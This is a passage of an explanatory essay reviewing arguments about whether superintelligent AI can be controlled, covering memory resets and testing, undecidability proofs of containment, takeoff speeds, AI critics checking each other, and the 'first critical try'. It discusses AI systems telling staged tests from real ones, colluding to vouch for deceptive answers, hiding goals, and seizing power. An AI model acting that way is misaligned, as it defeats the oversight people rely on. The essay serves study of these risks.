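Pope has a point, but the reply to him doesn't need animal analogies. Machine learning has its own examples, such as the boat that circled for points and the program that kept collecting shields. These were weak systems, though, and Pope expects stronger ones to turn out well. He thinks human values are easy for a system to learn and act on, so training would produce a system that cared about them before it produced one able to destroy civilization. Soares thinks a capable machine would obviously *know* what people want, but he doubts that it would care. Comparisons with animals can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how training works.

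### A prisoner whose guards can reset him

Pope and another researcher, Nora Belrose, made a stronger objection to the prison story in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They argued that developers, unlike jailers, can see every number inside the system they control, determine everything it perceives, and reset its memory after each experiment so that it can't adapt to them. Belrose added, in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), that developers can also cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or roll it back to an earlier state.

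With such powers, the kindergartners could leave the cell door open one morning and see whether the adult runs. If he stays, they could reset him to the moment he woke up and try again with a different guard or different weather, 300 times in all. If he would run on 1 percent of such mornings, a single trial would have a 99 percent chance of missing it, but all 300 together would have only about a 5 percent chance. He couldn't learn from the earlier trials because he wouldn't remember them. He would have lost his privacy and his chance to plan from one day to the next, which were most of what made him dangerous.

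Several replies have been made, of differing strength. Soares says that having a system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is very far from understanding what they do. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old has to choose among adult job candidates, some of whom are manipulative. Perfect brain scans of the candidates would not help the child much if she couldn't read them.

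Pope says this misses his argument. Developers don't have to understand the weights, because the training method uses them directly to work out which changes would improve the system's behavior. In Cotra's story, the child would have a device that slightly altered a candidate's brain each time she liked or disliked an answer. This would give her great power over the candidates, but it would make them better at giving answers she likes, which aren't necessarily good answers. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion under Byrnes's post, saying that training on human approval could teach a system to make subtle errors that fool its judges into scoring it too highly.

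The 300 mornings, like the tests of Bostrom's waiting machine, lose much of their value if the adult can tell a staged morning from a real one. Soares expects a superintelligence to find many ways to tell the difference.

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, gives a different reply. A system that keeps learning while it works changes after it is tested, so even reading the morning paper puts the test results in question. Kaj Sotala, a commenter, found this too strong. He argued that if someone had studied him for a year with access to his thoughts, the findings would not become worthless when he opened a newspaper, since adults keep most of their habits. Byrnes accepted that one newspaper would probably be harmless, but he had in mind changes over years. He expects employers to want a machine that can learn any job as it goes along, like the founder of a new company,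 and no standard test could cover every situation such machines would meet. He grants that the language models of the time did not learn this way, so his reply concerns machines that people might build later.

Belrose and Pope also hoped that each generation of controllable AI could help people control the next, even at very high levels of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, thought this would work if each generation could make sure that the next had the right goals. It might fail if each generation could only guard the next closely enough to get useful work out of it, because every system above human level might then be secretly hostile and rebel once its tasks became too hard for people to oversee. Even if each handover had a 95 percent chance of success, ten in a row would have only about a 60 percent chance.

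Finally, these powers help only if people use them. Tegmark's story has one cell and one group of nervous guards, but many companies and governments build AI. Byrnes argues that even if control had an easy technical solution, some of them would fail to apply it because they were in a hurry, thought it unnecessary or wanted to see what would happen.

So the kindergartners are a poor model of a competent laboratory, which could learn far more about the machine than the children could about their prisoner. The analogy fits better if the laboratory doesn't examine the machine, can't interpret what it records, or runs tests that the machine recognizes.

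### Brains or accumulated knowledge

Bostrom attributed humanity's dominance over the apes to cleverer brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), gave more of the credit to knowledge that groups build up over generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people also ate, but did not know how to prepare it properly.

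Maciej Cegłowski (2016), a programmer and essayist, raised a similar objection to Bostrom in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when much of it is spread across a civilization. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, they would need centuries to make microchips again.

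The history of the human brain supports his argument. People have had brains of roughly the present size for more than 100,000 years. For most of that time they lived in small bands, and an observer might not have guessed that they would one day decide the future of gorillas. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and human power has grown enormously since then, though the brain has hardly changed. An unarmed professor alone among hostile chimpanzees would still be in serious danger, despite her academic achievements.

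Even Tegmark's prisoner owes much of his advantage to what he has learned. A five-year-old's brain is already about nine-tenths of its adult size, and the adult can feed everyone mainly because other people taught him to read and to grow food.

Unlike the castaways, who would start from nothing, a superintelligence would begin with much of the knowledge that took humans thousands of years to collect, because developers already train AI systems on a large part of what people have written. Chimpanzees can't learn from human writing, and the comparison between the two species would look very different if they could. A superintelligence could also run as many copies, which could divide up the work and share what they learned.

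But some of human culture is not in books. Making a chip takes specialized factories, thousands of suppliers and technicians who know from experience why a machine is making an odd noise. A superintelligence that turned against people before it could replace them would soon lack the help it needs to make chips, like the castaways on Cegłowski's island. Henrich's account therefore implies that people have some protection for as long as the machine needs them. That protection weakens as people hand over the factories, much as the city in the earlier example lost its ability to run the water supply by hand.

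### The cat that won't get into the carrier

Cegłowski also doubted that intelligence brings power over less intelligent creatures. In his example, the physicist Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking can study cats for as long as he likes, but he can't make the cat go in if it doesn't want to. Hawking was almost completely paralyzed, but Cegłowski defended the example by arguing that a new AI on a server would have no body and would have to talk people into things. He thought even an able-bodied Einstein would do little better, because Einstein would have to use force, and in a fight his intelligence would matter less than the cat's claws.

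A cat may well stay out of its carrier on a given afternoon, but owners generally get their cats to the vet by putting food in the carrier, closing the bedroom door or asking someone to help. People also decide what most pet cats eat and whether they have kittens. Hawking could have asked a nurse to lift the cat. A machine without a body would need helpers too, and it might find them by offering money or something else they wanted.

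Cegłowski also argued that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. This could be true of a mind that had never encountered people. But a system trained on human writing has read millions of people explaining what they want and fear, whereas we have no comparable record from cats.

His best-known example is the Emu War of 1932, when an Australian officer and two men with two machine guns tried to wipe out emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered and survived. Cegłowski told the story as a defeat for a modern army, but the force was only those three men, and the government soon lost interest. Bounty hunters later killed tens of thousands of emus. On Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, emus had already died out in the nineteenth century after European settlers arrived.

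Mainland emus survived because the country was huge and few Australians cared enough to kill them all. This is some comfort if a superintelligence has little to gain from harming people, but less if people are in the way of something it wants, as the island emus were.

Cegłowski's roommate, the smartest person he ever met, spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. A superintelligence might be equally idle, but its developers would probably keep changing it until it was useful.

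### Why the analogies give no odds

Who comes out on top depends on which pair one chooses, and clever people can find a pair for either conclusion.

| Pair | Who usually gets their way | What seems to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity and chimpanzees | Humanity | Knowledge, tools and numbers |
| One unarmed person and a chimpanzee troop | The chimpanzees | Strength and numbers |
| A cat and its owner | The owner, after a struggle | Hands, doors and other people |
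| A patient and a surgeon | The patient, who can refuse | The law, and other surgeons to consult |

A patient knows far less medicine than a surgeon but can still refuse an operation, and can ask another surgeon whether it is necessary. People might control a superintelligence the same way if they could consult a second one that was not on its side. But the surgeon is only slightly more capable than the patient overall, and the police are stronger than both.

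Counting such cases cannot give us a probability, because there is no fair way to choose the sample. Adding more apes would not help. Humans dominate gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees for much the same reasons, so the three are closer to one observation than to three. These cases also all involve animals that could not inspect or train humans.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Gorillas were here before early humans, were physically stronger and were not hated by them, yet humans ended up in charge. So none of these conditions guarantees that people will stay in charge of a machine. Estimating how likely they are to lose control would require studying the machine and the people guarding it.

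## 2016–2021: the proof that no general containment test exists

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) built on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 to show that there can be no perfect test for harmful programs. They published a revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, overstated the result, because people might control a machine without a perfect test.

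### Why nobody can predict every program

Some computer programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Running the program doesn't always answer the question, because one that is still going after a year might finish the next day or never.

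Even a short program can be hard to predict. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A few lines of code can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. The program will finish only if the conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to find out whether it is since 1742.

Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. For any proposed procedure, someone can write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code, then runs forever if the procedure predicts it will finish and stops if the procedure predicts it will run forever. The procedure is wrong about that program, though it might still be right about millions of others.

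*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same trick directly to AI, using a hypothetical model that runs the safety test on its own code and misbehaves if it passes.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues took a different route from Turing's theorem to their own.

1. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will harm people.
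2. Take any computation, and seal it off so that it can't affect anything while it runs.
3. Write a new program that runs this computation and, if it finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if the computation finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
5. Testing the new program for harm therefore reveals whether the computation finishes. This would work for any computation, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there is no such procedure.

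The argument doesn't require anyone to run the harmful program. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and open a dam above a town if it finds one. A perfect test for harm would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the program would ever open the dam.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A completely sealed box would fail this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. In 2021 they claimed only that "total containment" is impossible. In a passage that was not in the preprint, they also accepted that approximate tests might bring the error rate as close to zero as people like.

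The argument so far doesn't depend on intelligence and applies just as well to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, but people use apps anyway, and no app has done so. Alfonseca and colleagues also raise a reasonable worry that doesn't come from the theorem. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, because machines that learn are harder to predict.

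To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* assumes that the machine can run any program and that its input may contain any program. Predicting what the machine will do with every input would then require predicting what every program will do. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. They added that a person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons. An employer can hire an accountant without solving the halting problem, even though she could search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture and open a dam if she found one.

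### Recognizing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. They argue that this follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that property. If "displays superintelligence" is such a property, there is no general test for it.

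Rice's theorem covers only what a program does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that people can always check how a program is written, for example whether its description has at most 100 states.

The theorem also doesn't prevent people from recognizing a particular superintelligence. People could see that Deep Blue was good at chess when it beat the world champion, without a general test of chess programs. Similarly, if a machine cured several diseases and won every negotiation, people would have little doubt about its abilities. A machine might hide its abilities, as Bostrom warned, but that problem would remain even if Rice's theorem were false.

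### Machines that people can check

CSER's main objection is that engineers only have to judge the program they are about to run, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

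Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answered that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the world. They thought the machine would need both to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. But engineers can write very simple programs in a general-purpose language, including the one that prints "I am not dangerous". The better, practical reply is that nobody knows how to write a superintelligence that people could check. CSER grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

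The theorem does count against letting developers build whatever they like and having an inspector test the result. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should instead build AI from parts already proved safe, and combine them only in ways that keep the whole safe. They would also require every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. The 2025 journal version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but they admit in the preprint that a machine guaranteed to stop isn't necessarily aligned. The guarantee only makes it possible, in principle, to determine whether the machine is aligned.

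### Tests that are allowed to reject harmless machines

A test can also avoid the theorem by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. Suppose engineers write 1,000 programs, of which 900 are harmless. The test proves that 200 are safe and rejects the other 800. No harmful program gets through, but the test also rejects 700 harmless ones.

Turing's theorem guarantees that such a test will reject infinitely many harmless programs. If it rejected only a finite number, someone could put them on a list of exceptions and have a perfect test. But the rejected programs may not include any that people need. Two programs can do the same thing even though one is much easier to check, so engineers may be able to rewrite a rejected program until it passes.

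Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, said in the Max Planck Society press release that the result makes a containment algorithm "unusable". A time limit would make it usable again, because the machine would stay off if the algorithm had not finished by the deadline.

People could also check each output before it takes effect, instead of predicting everything the machine will ever do. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that replaces any output it disapproves of with a harmless one. This works for any machine that is guaranteed to stop, though it takes extra computing and the replacements may be less useful. They think the main difficulty is defining what the filter should approve. A filter could easily block numbers above 1, but it would be much harder to tell whether a recipe for a new drug will harm someone in ten years.

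"Harm" has no agreed formal definition. A vaccine that saves a thousand people and kills one is harmful under some definitions and not under others. The proof rules out a perfect test under any definition by which some program does harm and a sealed-off computation doesn't. But the lack of an agreed definition is a serious problem for the cautious test and the filter, because both can apply their designers' definition with complete reliability and still let through something that people would call harm.

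### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem is about idealized machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, which makes halting predictable in principle. For example, a machine with 10 bits of memory has 2^10, or 1,024, states. If it receives no input and is still running after 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever.

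But this method soon becomes useless, because a machine with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need to be checked by an even bigger one.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem therefore remains even if systems are finite. In the worst case, even one fixed finite system can take too long to check, and no procedure can verify a safety property across all finite systems. CSER's objection applies to the second point, since people don't need to check every system. The first point is more worrying, but it is about the worst case, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that many safety properties may be easier to check.

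He also considers machines that rewrite themselves, and proves that no general procedure can tell whether a machine that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a machine that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting guarantee. People could again be cautious and allow only changes proven safe, but the machine would then miss some harmless improvements.

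To show how hard small programs can be to predict, Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers", simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. Two researchers found the record holder among machines with five internal states in 1989. It runs for 47,176,870 steps. When the paper was written, nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record stands. So people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but this one took 35 years, and the machines were far simpler than any AI.

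### Yampolskiy: control with complete certainty

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim of impossibility. They argue from the halting problem that *perfect* alignment is unattainable, and propose letting AI systems with different goals keep each other in check. They measured how language models' opinions shifted in ten ethical debates, which is little evidence that rival machines could restrain a superintelligence.

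Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also demands perfection in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
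| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because he could use a workout |

He argues that none of the four types of control gives people both safety and control with 100 percent certainty. His example against explicit control is the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. Under delegated control, the machine makes the decisions, so people are not in control. The other two types trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

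The "Disobey!" paradox shows that no machine can obey every possible order. But no soldier or dog can obey "Disobey!" either, and nobody loses anything they wanted when a machine fails to. The machine could reply that the order contradicts itself and wait for another.

The argument against delegated control applies only to control in the narrow sense of people making the decisions, since a machine that makes them could still act as people would wish. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent adviser would by definition have different values from ours, since it would be of little use if it shared them. This doesn't follow, since a doctor can want her patient to get well as much as he does and still be useful because she knows more medicine.

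Yampolskiy requires 100 percent safety because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. No bridge or vaccine meets this standard. Extinction is much worse than a collapsed bridge, which is a reason to demand a very low risk, but not evidence that a risk of one in a million is no better than one in two.

Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that is as successful as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people could not regulate a superintelligence because they could not model one. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator. Others can work without modelling what they control, as a fence does when it keeps a bull in a field.

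Yampolskiy quotes people who disagree with him, including Yudkowsky, who said he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if researchers had 200 years and no penalty for failing. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known pessimists, but he did not think the problem unsolvable. His pessimism comes largely from the shortage of time and the consequences of failure.

### Uncontrollable by definition

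Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that nobody needs to study any actual machine to know that people can't control a superintelligence. His argument has ten steps, but these do most of the work:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any human.
2. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
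3. Therefore no human can limit what a superintelligence can do.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is a matter of definition, but the second is not, and it nearly restates the conclusion. Rudnick himself gives an example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. A parasitic fungus invades an ant's muscles and makes it climb a plant and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus grows out of its body. He says his premise applies only to superintelligences, and suggests that limits may stop working above some threshold of intelligence. He admits that the reason for such a difference is unknown.

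To support the premise, he cites Yudkowsky's AI-box games and compares controlling a superintelligence to playing chess against AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat. Both are empirical evidence, so the argument no longer rests on definitions alone. But the chess comparison assumes that the two sides start on equal terms. Even a weak player can beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero has only a king, and people could also start with an advantage, such as control of the machine's power supply.

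Rudnick considers two further objections. People might give a machine a goal before it becomes superintelligent, which it then keeps as it improves, or a superintelligence might agree to be limited. He accepts that both are possible but calls them "insignificant" control, because the machine could change its mind. Significant control, he argues, has to last as long as the machine does, and even a cosmic ray could alter its goals by flipping a bit in its memory.

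This change in the definition excludes alignment from the start, since an aligned machine behaves well because its own goals lead it to. It also sets a standard that nobody can meet, however intelligent, if significant control requires a guarantee against every accident such as a cosmic ray strike. Rudnick thinks an even more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, but such an accident could undo that machine's work too.

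## 2018–2025: whether there must be a first critical try

Bostrom expected people to get only one chance partly because he thought the first superintelligence might gain power too fast for anyone to stop it. Gradualists reply that AI will improve in many small steps, with many systems of similar ability at each step. If they are right, people will meet weak versions of most dangers before the strong ones, and no single machine will be able to overpower everyone else.

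### How slow a slow takeoff is

The best-known defense of gradualism is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being useful to being far more capable than people. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse superintelligence would affect the economy and military power almost as much. He concluded that by the time anyone has a machine that could have conquered the world of 2018, others will have machines nearly as good and will have used them to improve their defenses.

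Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

Most inventions start out as poor versions of themselves. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds. Christiano acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is in some ways a slightly worse human, but it is useless as a scientist. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers will make each weak AI system as useful as they can. He still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky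 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Gradual progress can also be quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

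Whether that leaves time for repair depends on how long a repair takes. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to notice a fault, find its cause and fix it. It could do this six times in Davidson's three years. If the same progress took three months, the period would end before the laboratory had fixed the first fault.

### Many systems that watch each other

Eric Drexler had suggested surrounding superhuman machines with barriers, an idea Vinge rejected, but Drexler later questioned whether there would be one machine to contain. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating documents, designing engines or helping to build new AI services. Together, these services could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, although none would need plans for the world as a whole. A translation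 service might need to know about many subjects, but its only task would be to turn one text into another.

People could use some of these systems to check the others. The systems might collude, for instance by all vouching for the same deceptive answer, but Drexler thought people could easily prevent this, because collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows, as they differ more in their knowledge and roles, and as they know less about each other's situation. It is hardest when a single defector can ruin it. He proposed having several different systems suggest answers and several others criticize them, with no system remembering earlier problems.

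For example, suppose each of ten critics would go along with a deception 80 percent of the time. If they decide independently, all ten go along with it only about 11 percent of the time. If they are ten copies of one program and see the same material, they all make the same choice, so the deception succeeds 80 percent of the time, as often as it would with a single critic.

People must also be able to recognize the honest critic. If nine systems approve a bridge design and one warns that it will collapse, somebody has to work out whether the warning is correct. Drexler also recognized other risks, including that someone could use AI services to build a dangerous agent of the traditional kind.

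In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. The abstract model fits poorly in one way that matters for safety, because the same AI model may well serve as both designer and critic. Companies now sell general models that can translate, design and criticize.

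### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave another reason to expect time for repair. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they argued that AI changes the world only when people put it to use, and that this takes decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will be unimportant.

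Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers could not put unsafe cars on the road to gather experience. Failures along the way can also be survivable. Epic, a software company, sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

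Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished what a system can do from how much power it has. They accepted that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but thought people could stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They recommended ordinary engineering precautions, such as auditing systems regularly, limiting each system's access to what its task requires, and making its actions reversible. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to invent more safeguards of this kind as AI spreads.

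They are confident partly because they believe that people who use AI will remain about as capable as AI alone. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of the original essay's main claims, including that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment.

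Slow adoption gives people time to deal with harms that arise when customers use AI. It offers much less protection from a system that is already dangerous inside the company that built it, because the company can use a new model for its own research long before hospitals buy it. The essay also leaves out military AI, where a machine could gain power most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor presented their account as the median outcome and said they did not know what would come after it.

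### Point 3 of "AGI Ruin"

Even if progress is gradual, there could still be a first time that safety depends on a machine's choice. Yudkowsky made this central to his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In point 3, he wrote that humans "need to get alignment right on the 'first critical try'" at running a system with a "dangerous" level of intelligence. He defined a dangerous level as one at which an unaligned system kills everybody on Earth, so nobody can try again.

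By this definition, a system is dangerous because of what it could do, whether or not its makers have released it or asked it to do anything risky. Yudkowsky's examples include a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself, and one that could use any two-way channel to manipulate people as if they were machinery.

In the same point, Yudkowsky granted that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems that would not kill them if something went wrong, but they cannot learn from an error that kills everyone. He thought that if people could go back four years after each catastrophe and try again, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He also wrote that he would accept a powerful, useful system with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

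By itself, point 3 does not make disaster likely, since a task that allows only one attempt can still be easy, like packing a parachute. To conclude that people will probably fail, Yudkowsky also needs to show that weaker systems will teach them too little. One reason he gives later in the essay is that some problems will appear only in very capable systems. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. He argues that if such deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of the problems with a superintelligence will first appear after deception does.

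In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accused Yudkowsky of often equivocating between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted the first and rejected the second. The accusation is unfair to point 3, which explicitly allows for learning from weaker systems. But it is a good warning, because readers who accept the obvious first claim may not notice that the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the doubtful second one.

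Suppose a design has five hidden faults, any of which would be fatal in a superintelligence, and tests on weaker systems find each one with 95 percent probability. The tests would find all five about 77 percent of the time. But if one of the faults can't occur in a weaker system, testing weaker systems won't reveal it. People would have to predict it or find a way to produce it artificially.

Sam Marks had also privately written down his disagreements with the essay. He thought the phrase "first critical try" understated how much people could learn from non-critical tries. He pointed out that systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, like a four-year-old who denies eating chocolate when it is all over her face. Developers could then study deception while it was still harmless.

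Christiano added that training makes it hard for a system to hide its abilities. Developers reward impressive performance, so training tends to weed out systems that hold back. This is a reasonable answer to Bostrom's worry about machines that deliberately fail difficult tests, but it doesn't help against a machine that hides only its goals, because that machine could work as hard as possible for years and be rewarded for it.

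Christiano also doubted that developers would face a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones. He expected them to keep training their systems along the way, with each only a little more capable than the last. But a gradual change can carry a system past a threshold. A child grows only a few millimeters a month, but one day she can reach the front door handle for the first time. Even if her parents had watched her play happily indoors until then, they wouldn't know whether she liked it there or couldn't get out.

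*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that steady, predictable improvement could end in a jump, because once a system can do research without help, developers may find it hard to stop before it becomes much more competent than people.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would eventually become wildly superhuman and might disempower people in an abrupt coup. He also agreed that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they might not have to solve it until it was too late. In his view, this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

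Marks was more hopeful about companies. Nobody can sell software for running a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things, so some businesses will have to solve alignment problems to make money. But this only gives them a reason to fix faults that customers notice, because a fault that stays hidden until the machine could win would not reduce sales.

### Getting it right without failing first

In 2024, Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step argument about power-seeking AI appeared earlier, examined the phrase "first critical try" and noted that it can apply to almost anything. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since someone who swallows a deadly poison won't get to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is extremely unlikely. A critical try is frightening when it has a substantial chance of failure.

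Success doesn't always depend on skill, either. Carlsmith imagined scientists planning a small experiment near a supervolcano. They give the experiment a 10 percent chance of setting off an eruption that kills everyone, so going ahead would be reckless. Yet the volcano may in fact be stable, in which case even a clumsy experiment would be safe. Similarly, training might rarely produce machines that fake good behavior, but people would still be taking an unacceptable risk if they relied on this before they knew it.

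People sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, and Carlsmith gave the moon landing as an example. NASA prepared for it in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to be informative. Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometers of the lunar surface two months before Apollo 11 touched down. For Carlsmith, the core of the worry about AI is that people may be unable to prepare in this way. An AI whose goal is to take over has a reason to behave differently in a rehearsal than in the real situation.

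*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that engineers don't have to build the same bridge a hundred times to make it safe if the blueprints are good enough. Physicists knew before the first nuclear test that the bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. By the same reasoning, researchers could work through many failed alignment methods before anyone builds a dangerous machine, so the first critical try need not be their first attempt to find a method. The main danger, according to the post, is that someone will build the machine before a method is ready.

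A reader replied that space probes have failed despite years of work by brilliant engineers. Bridge builders rely on theories tested against centuries of earlier bridges, but they can also go wrong when they move beyond that experience. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was unusually slender for its length, and in 1940 the wind shook it to pieces four months after it opened. Physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one of the ingredients would react. In both cases, experts with a good theory made a mistake that other engineers could learn from. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a trained system's goals will change as it becomes more capable.

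*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* also points out that people choose the conditions under which the machine starts. The program AlphaGo became better at Go than any person, but its designers had limited it to legal moves in that one game, and the limit held however well it played. The post concedes that nobody is close to limiting a general system so strictly. People want general systems because they can do things that their designers didn't list in advance.

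### Four ways that AI could be able to take over

Carlsmith tied the first critical try to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. In his account, people are safe from a takeover, whatever an AI wants, until it is strong enough to take over the world. After that, their safety depends on the AI choosing not to. Some critics say that people have already had many tries, since today's systems are fairly general and nobody has lost control of the world. Carlsmith's definition answers this objection, because those tries weren't critical if none of the systems could have taken over.

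The point at which a system could first take over may be hard to identify. Suppose four generations of a system would have a 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent chance of taking over if they tried. No obvious line separates the systems that could win from those that couldn't. If the first generation tried, it would almost certainly fail and people would learn from the attempt. If the first three waited, the first attempt anyone saw would probably succeed.

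Carlsmith distinguished four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What has to happen for disaster | How people might avoid the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single system |
| Coordination | Enough systems agree to try together | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and stop systems from coordinating |
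| Short-term correlation | Enough systems seize power within a short time, without any agreement | Keep the ability to recover from many rebellions at once |
| Long-term correlation | Enough systems seize power over a long time, without any agreement | Notice and reverse each seizure before the next |

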